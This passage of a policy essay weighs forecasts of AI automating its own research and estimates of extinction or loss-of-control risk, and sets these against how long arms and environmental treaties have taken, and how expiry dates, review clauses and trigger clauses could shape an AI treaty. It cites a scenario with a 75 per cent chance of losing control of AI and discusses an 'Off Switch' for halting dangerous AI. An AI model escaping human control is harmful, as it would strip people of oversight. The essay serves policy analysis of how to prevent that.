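According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the measurements Anthropic released in June 2026 included a test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched a human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In a longer project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved an improvement of 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

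The length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time people need to do them, has also grown exponentially. IFP puts the long-term doubling time at about seven months, and The Next Web reports that it has shortened to about four.

These results do not yet settle whether AI as a whole is advancing faster. Anthropic's own tests showed its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier ones, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent acceleration. IFP gives several reasons automation might have only a modest effect. For example, researchers could run short of data, or skills that AI learns on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to less tidy work. Automation may also already be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

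### Turning forecasts into a yearly risk

Forecasts of when AI will take over its own research differ by several years. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR model predicts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032. Expert opinion has also moved quickly. In a 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

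Estimates of the danger differ much more. Scher and colleagues start from a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which is about 0.5 per cent a year if spread evenly over 20 years (the first row of the table above). Sceptics such as LeCun would presumably give a lower figure.

The scenario Gan uses is at the other extreme. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and gives a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI over 18 months of full-speed development, or about 60 per cent a year. The 18 months begin only once AI can fully automate software engineering, so the figure does not describe the risk today. The group also suggests limiting the risk from each company to 1 per cent a month. A company that stayed within that limit could still create a risk of about 11 per cent a year, which is higher than the figure in the third row of the table.

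The inputs are too far apart for a government to use the model to decide what to do, but the model does show what a critic has to believe. At 0.5 per cent a year, a five-year wait is reasonable if it improves the chance of a good treaty by 35 per cent, say from 30 to 41 per cent. At 60 per cent a year, no plausible improvement would justify the wait.

### How long treaties take

After governments decide to have a treaty, they must negotiate a text, and enough of them must ratify it, before it takes effect. The calculation so far leaves out this delay.

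| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed or signed | In force | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START | 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | About 10 years |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |
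| Arms Trade Treaty | 2000–02 | April 2013 | December 2014 | About 13 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | 2024 | Not yet | 7 years so far |

The start dates are somewhat arbitrary. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee began the history of the Arms Trade Treaty with informal discussions held long before the intensive negotiations of 2012 and 2013 (transcript on openparliament.ca). The two fastest agreements built on earlier ones. New START took much of its inspection system from START, and the Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention.

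Ratification alone can take years. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, tallies 50 agreements. The 29 on intellectual property took a median of 3.6 years to enter into force after governments had agreed the text. The other 21 took a median of 1.9 years, although they typically needed 20 ratifications instead of five. Requiring more ratifications evidently doesn't have to make a treaty slower. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two, but US ratification might require Senate approval.

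If talks began in early 2027 and took as long as those for the Montreal Protocol, an AI treaty would enter into force in 2029, after the date by which company leaders expect to have automated AI research. If it took as long as START, it would enter into force in 2039. Negotiating time also makes waiting harder to justify. If each treaty needs four years of talks and ratification, the break-even ratio for a five-year wait rises from 1.45 to 1.58 at a yearly risk of 3 per cent, and from 1.87 to 2.01 at 10 per cent. Governments could offset some of this increase by drafting treaty text and building inspection tools while they wait.

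A treaty in force may also achieve little. The Global Strategy Lab, a research group, found little earlier evidence on whether treaties serve their intended purpose. Its own study of past treaties, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included means of enforcement. This is a reason to choose low values for both q1 and q2, but it favours waiting only if the extra time would produce stronger enforcement.

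### Framework conventions, expiry dates and reviews

Some treaty designs let governments act early and correct their mistakes later. A framework convention postpones the detailed limits so governments don't have to guess them now, but the limits may never follow. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, propose listing the planned protocols in the convention, with timelines for negotiating them. The Council of Europe's convention has no such timetable. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the convention's flexible principles but expects its exemptions to limit its effect.

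*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes reversing this order. Governments would limit training compute immediately and decide later when to relax the limit. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safe development. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. This responds directly to critics who say too little is known, because the research they want would take place while the limit was in force. But governments would have to accept the most demanding part of the treaty first.

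Many treaties have had expiry dates. START was to last 15 years and New START ten, with a possible extension of five. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. So when a government signs a temporary limit, neither it nor the limit's supporters can be sure whether the limit will lapse or become permanent. Finke also expects companies that are confident a limit will expire to prepare for a burst of development afterward. They could buy chips and collect data during the agreement, then train much larger models as soon as it ended.

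Much depends on what happens if the parties disagree when the limit is due to end. If it lapses by default, the government that most wants to race can end it by refusing to extend it. If it continues until everyone agrees to lift it, a government that benefits from the existing balance of power can keep it in place indefinitely.

Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. He chose four months partly because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The MIRI draft requires twelve months. Shorter notice makes it easier to sign a treaty that might prove mistaken, but leaves the other parties less time to respond.

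Review clauses can correct an outdated compute threshold if they work quickly enough. *Article XIV*, part of If Anyone Builds It's model treaty against superintelligence, schedules a review conference three years after the treaty enters into force, and all parties must accept any amendment to the main text. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the threshold would be out of date by a factor of 216 by the time the conference met, so a technical body like the one in the MIRI draft would have to revise it more often. Such a body can correct a bad estimate, but it cannot resolve a disagreement between governments over whether to have a limit at all.

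### Limits that wait for a warning sign

A trigger clause would restrict AI development only after agreed evidence of danger appeared. IFP's thresholds for automated AI research would work this way. IFP argues that they could help opposing camps compromise, because some of them disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks fully automated research is decades away loses little by accepting a limit that applies only once such research exists.

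This could make a treaty more likely to succeed even if its trigger were imperfect. Suppose an immediate limit has a 20 per cent chance of adoption, while a conditional one has a 50 per cent chance and its trigger would work in time in 60 per cent of cases. The conditional treaty then has a 30 per cent chance of being both adopted and useful. (These figures are also only illustrative.)

AI companies' safety frameworks already contain similar rules, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold. When results are uncertain, a company can add safeguards as a precaution, but two rival governments would have to decide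 whether an ambiguous test required both of them to stop.

A treaty that required a pause once AI progress accelerated could have been hard to apply in 2026, because Anthropic's tests would have supported a pause and Epoch AI's would not. Finke finds a similar problem with conditions for lifting a limit. Calendar dates are easy to check but are a poor guide to the danger, while progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to verify. Chip use would probably be easier to check than a model's ability to do research, but less informative as a warning sign. Disputes over such conditions also take time. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will nearly triple during a six-month dispute.

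Trigger clauses therefore answer the objection that governments would be restricting harmless technology. They don't settle who judges the evidence, which Wagman's pact would also have to specify. Governments would still need to work on enforcement early, because a limit that can suddenly apply requires inspectors who are ready. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI, which they call an "Off Switch", before deciding whether to use it.

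Negotiators can reduce the disputes by choosing what happens when nobody agrees. Under the Iran nuclear deal, if a participating power complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its legality. A similar rule for AI would have to apply to the United States and China themselves. They might find it easier to accept now, while neither can be sure which will be ahead when the warning comes.
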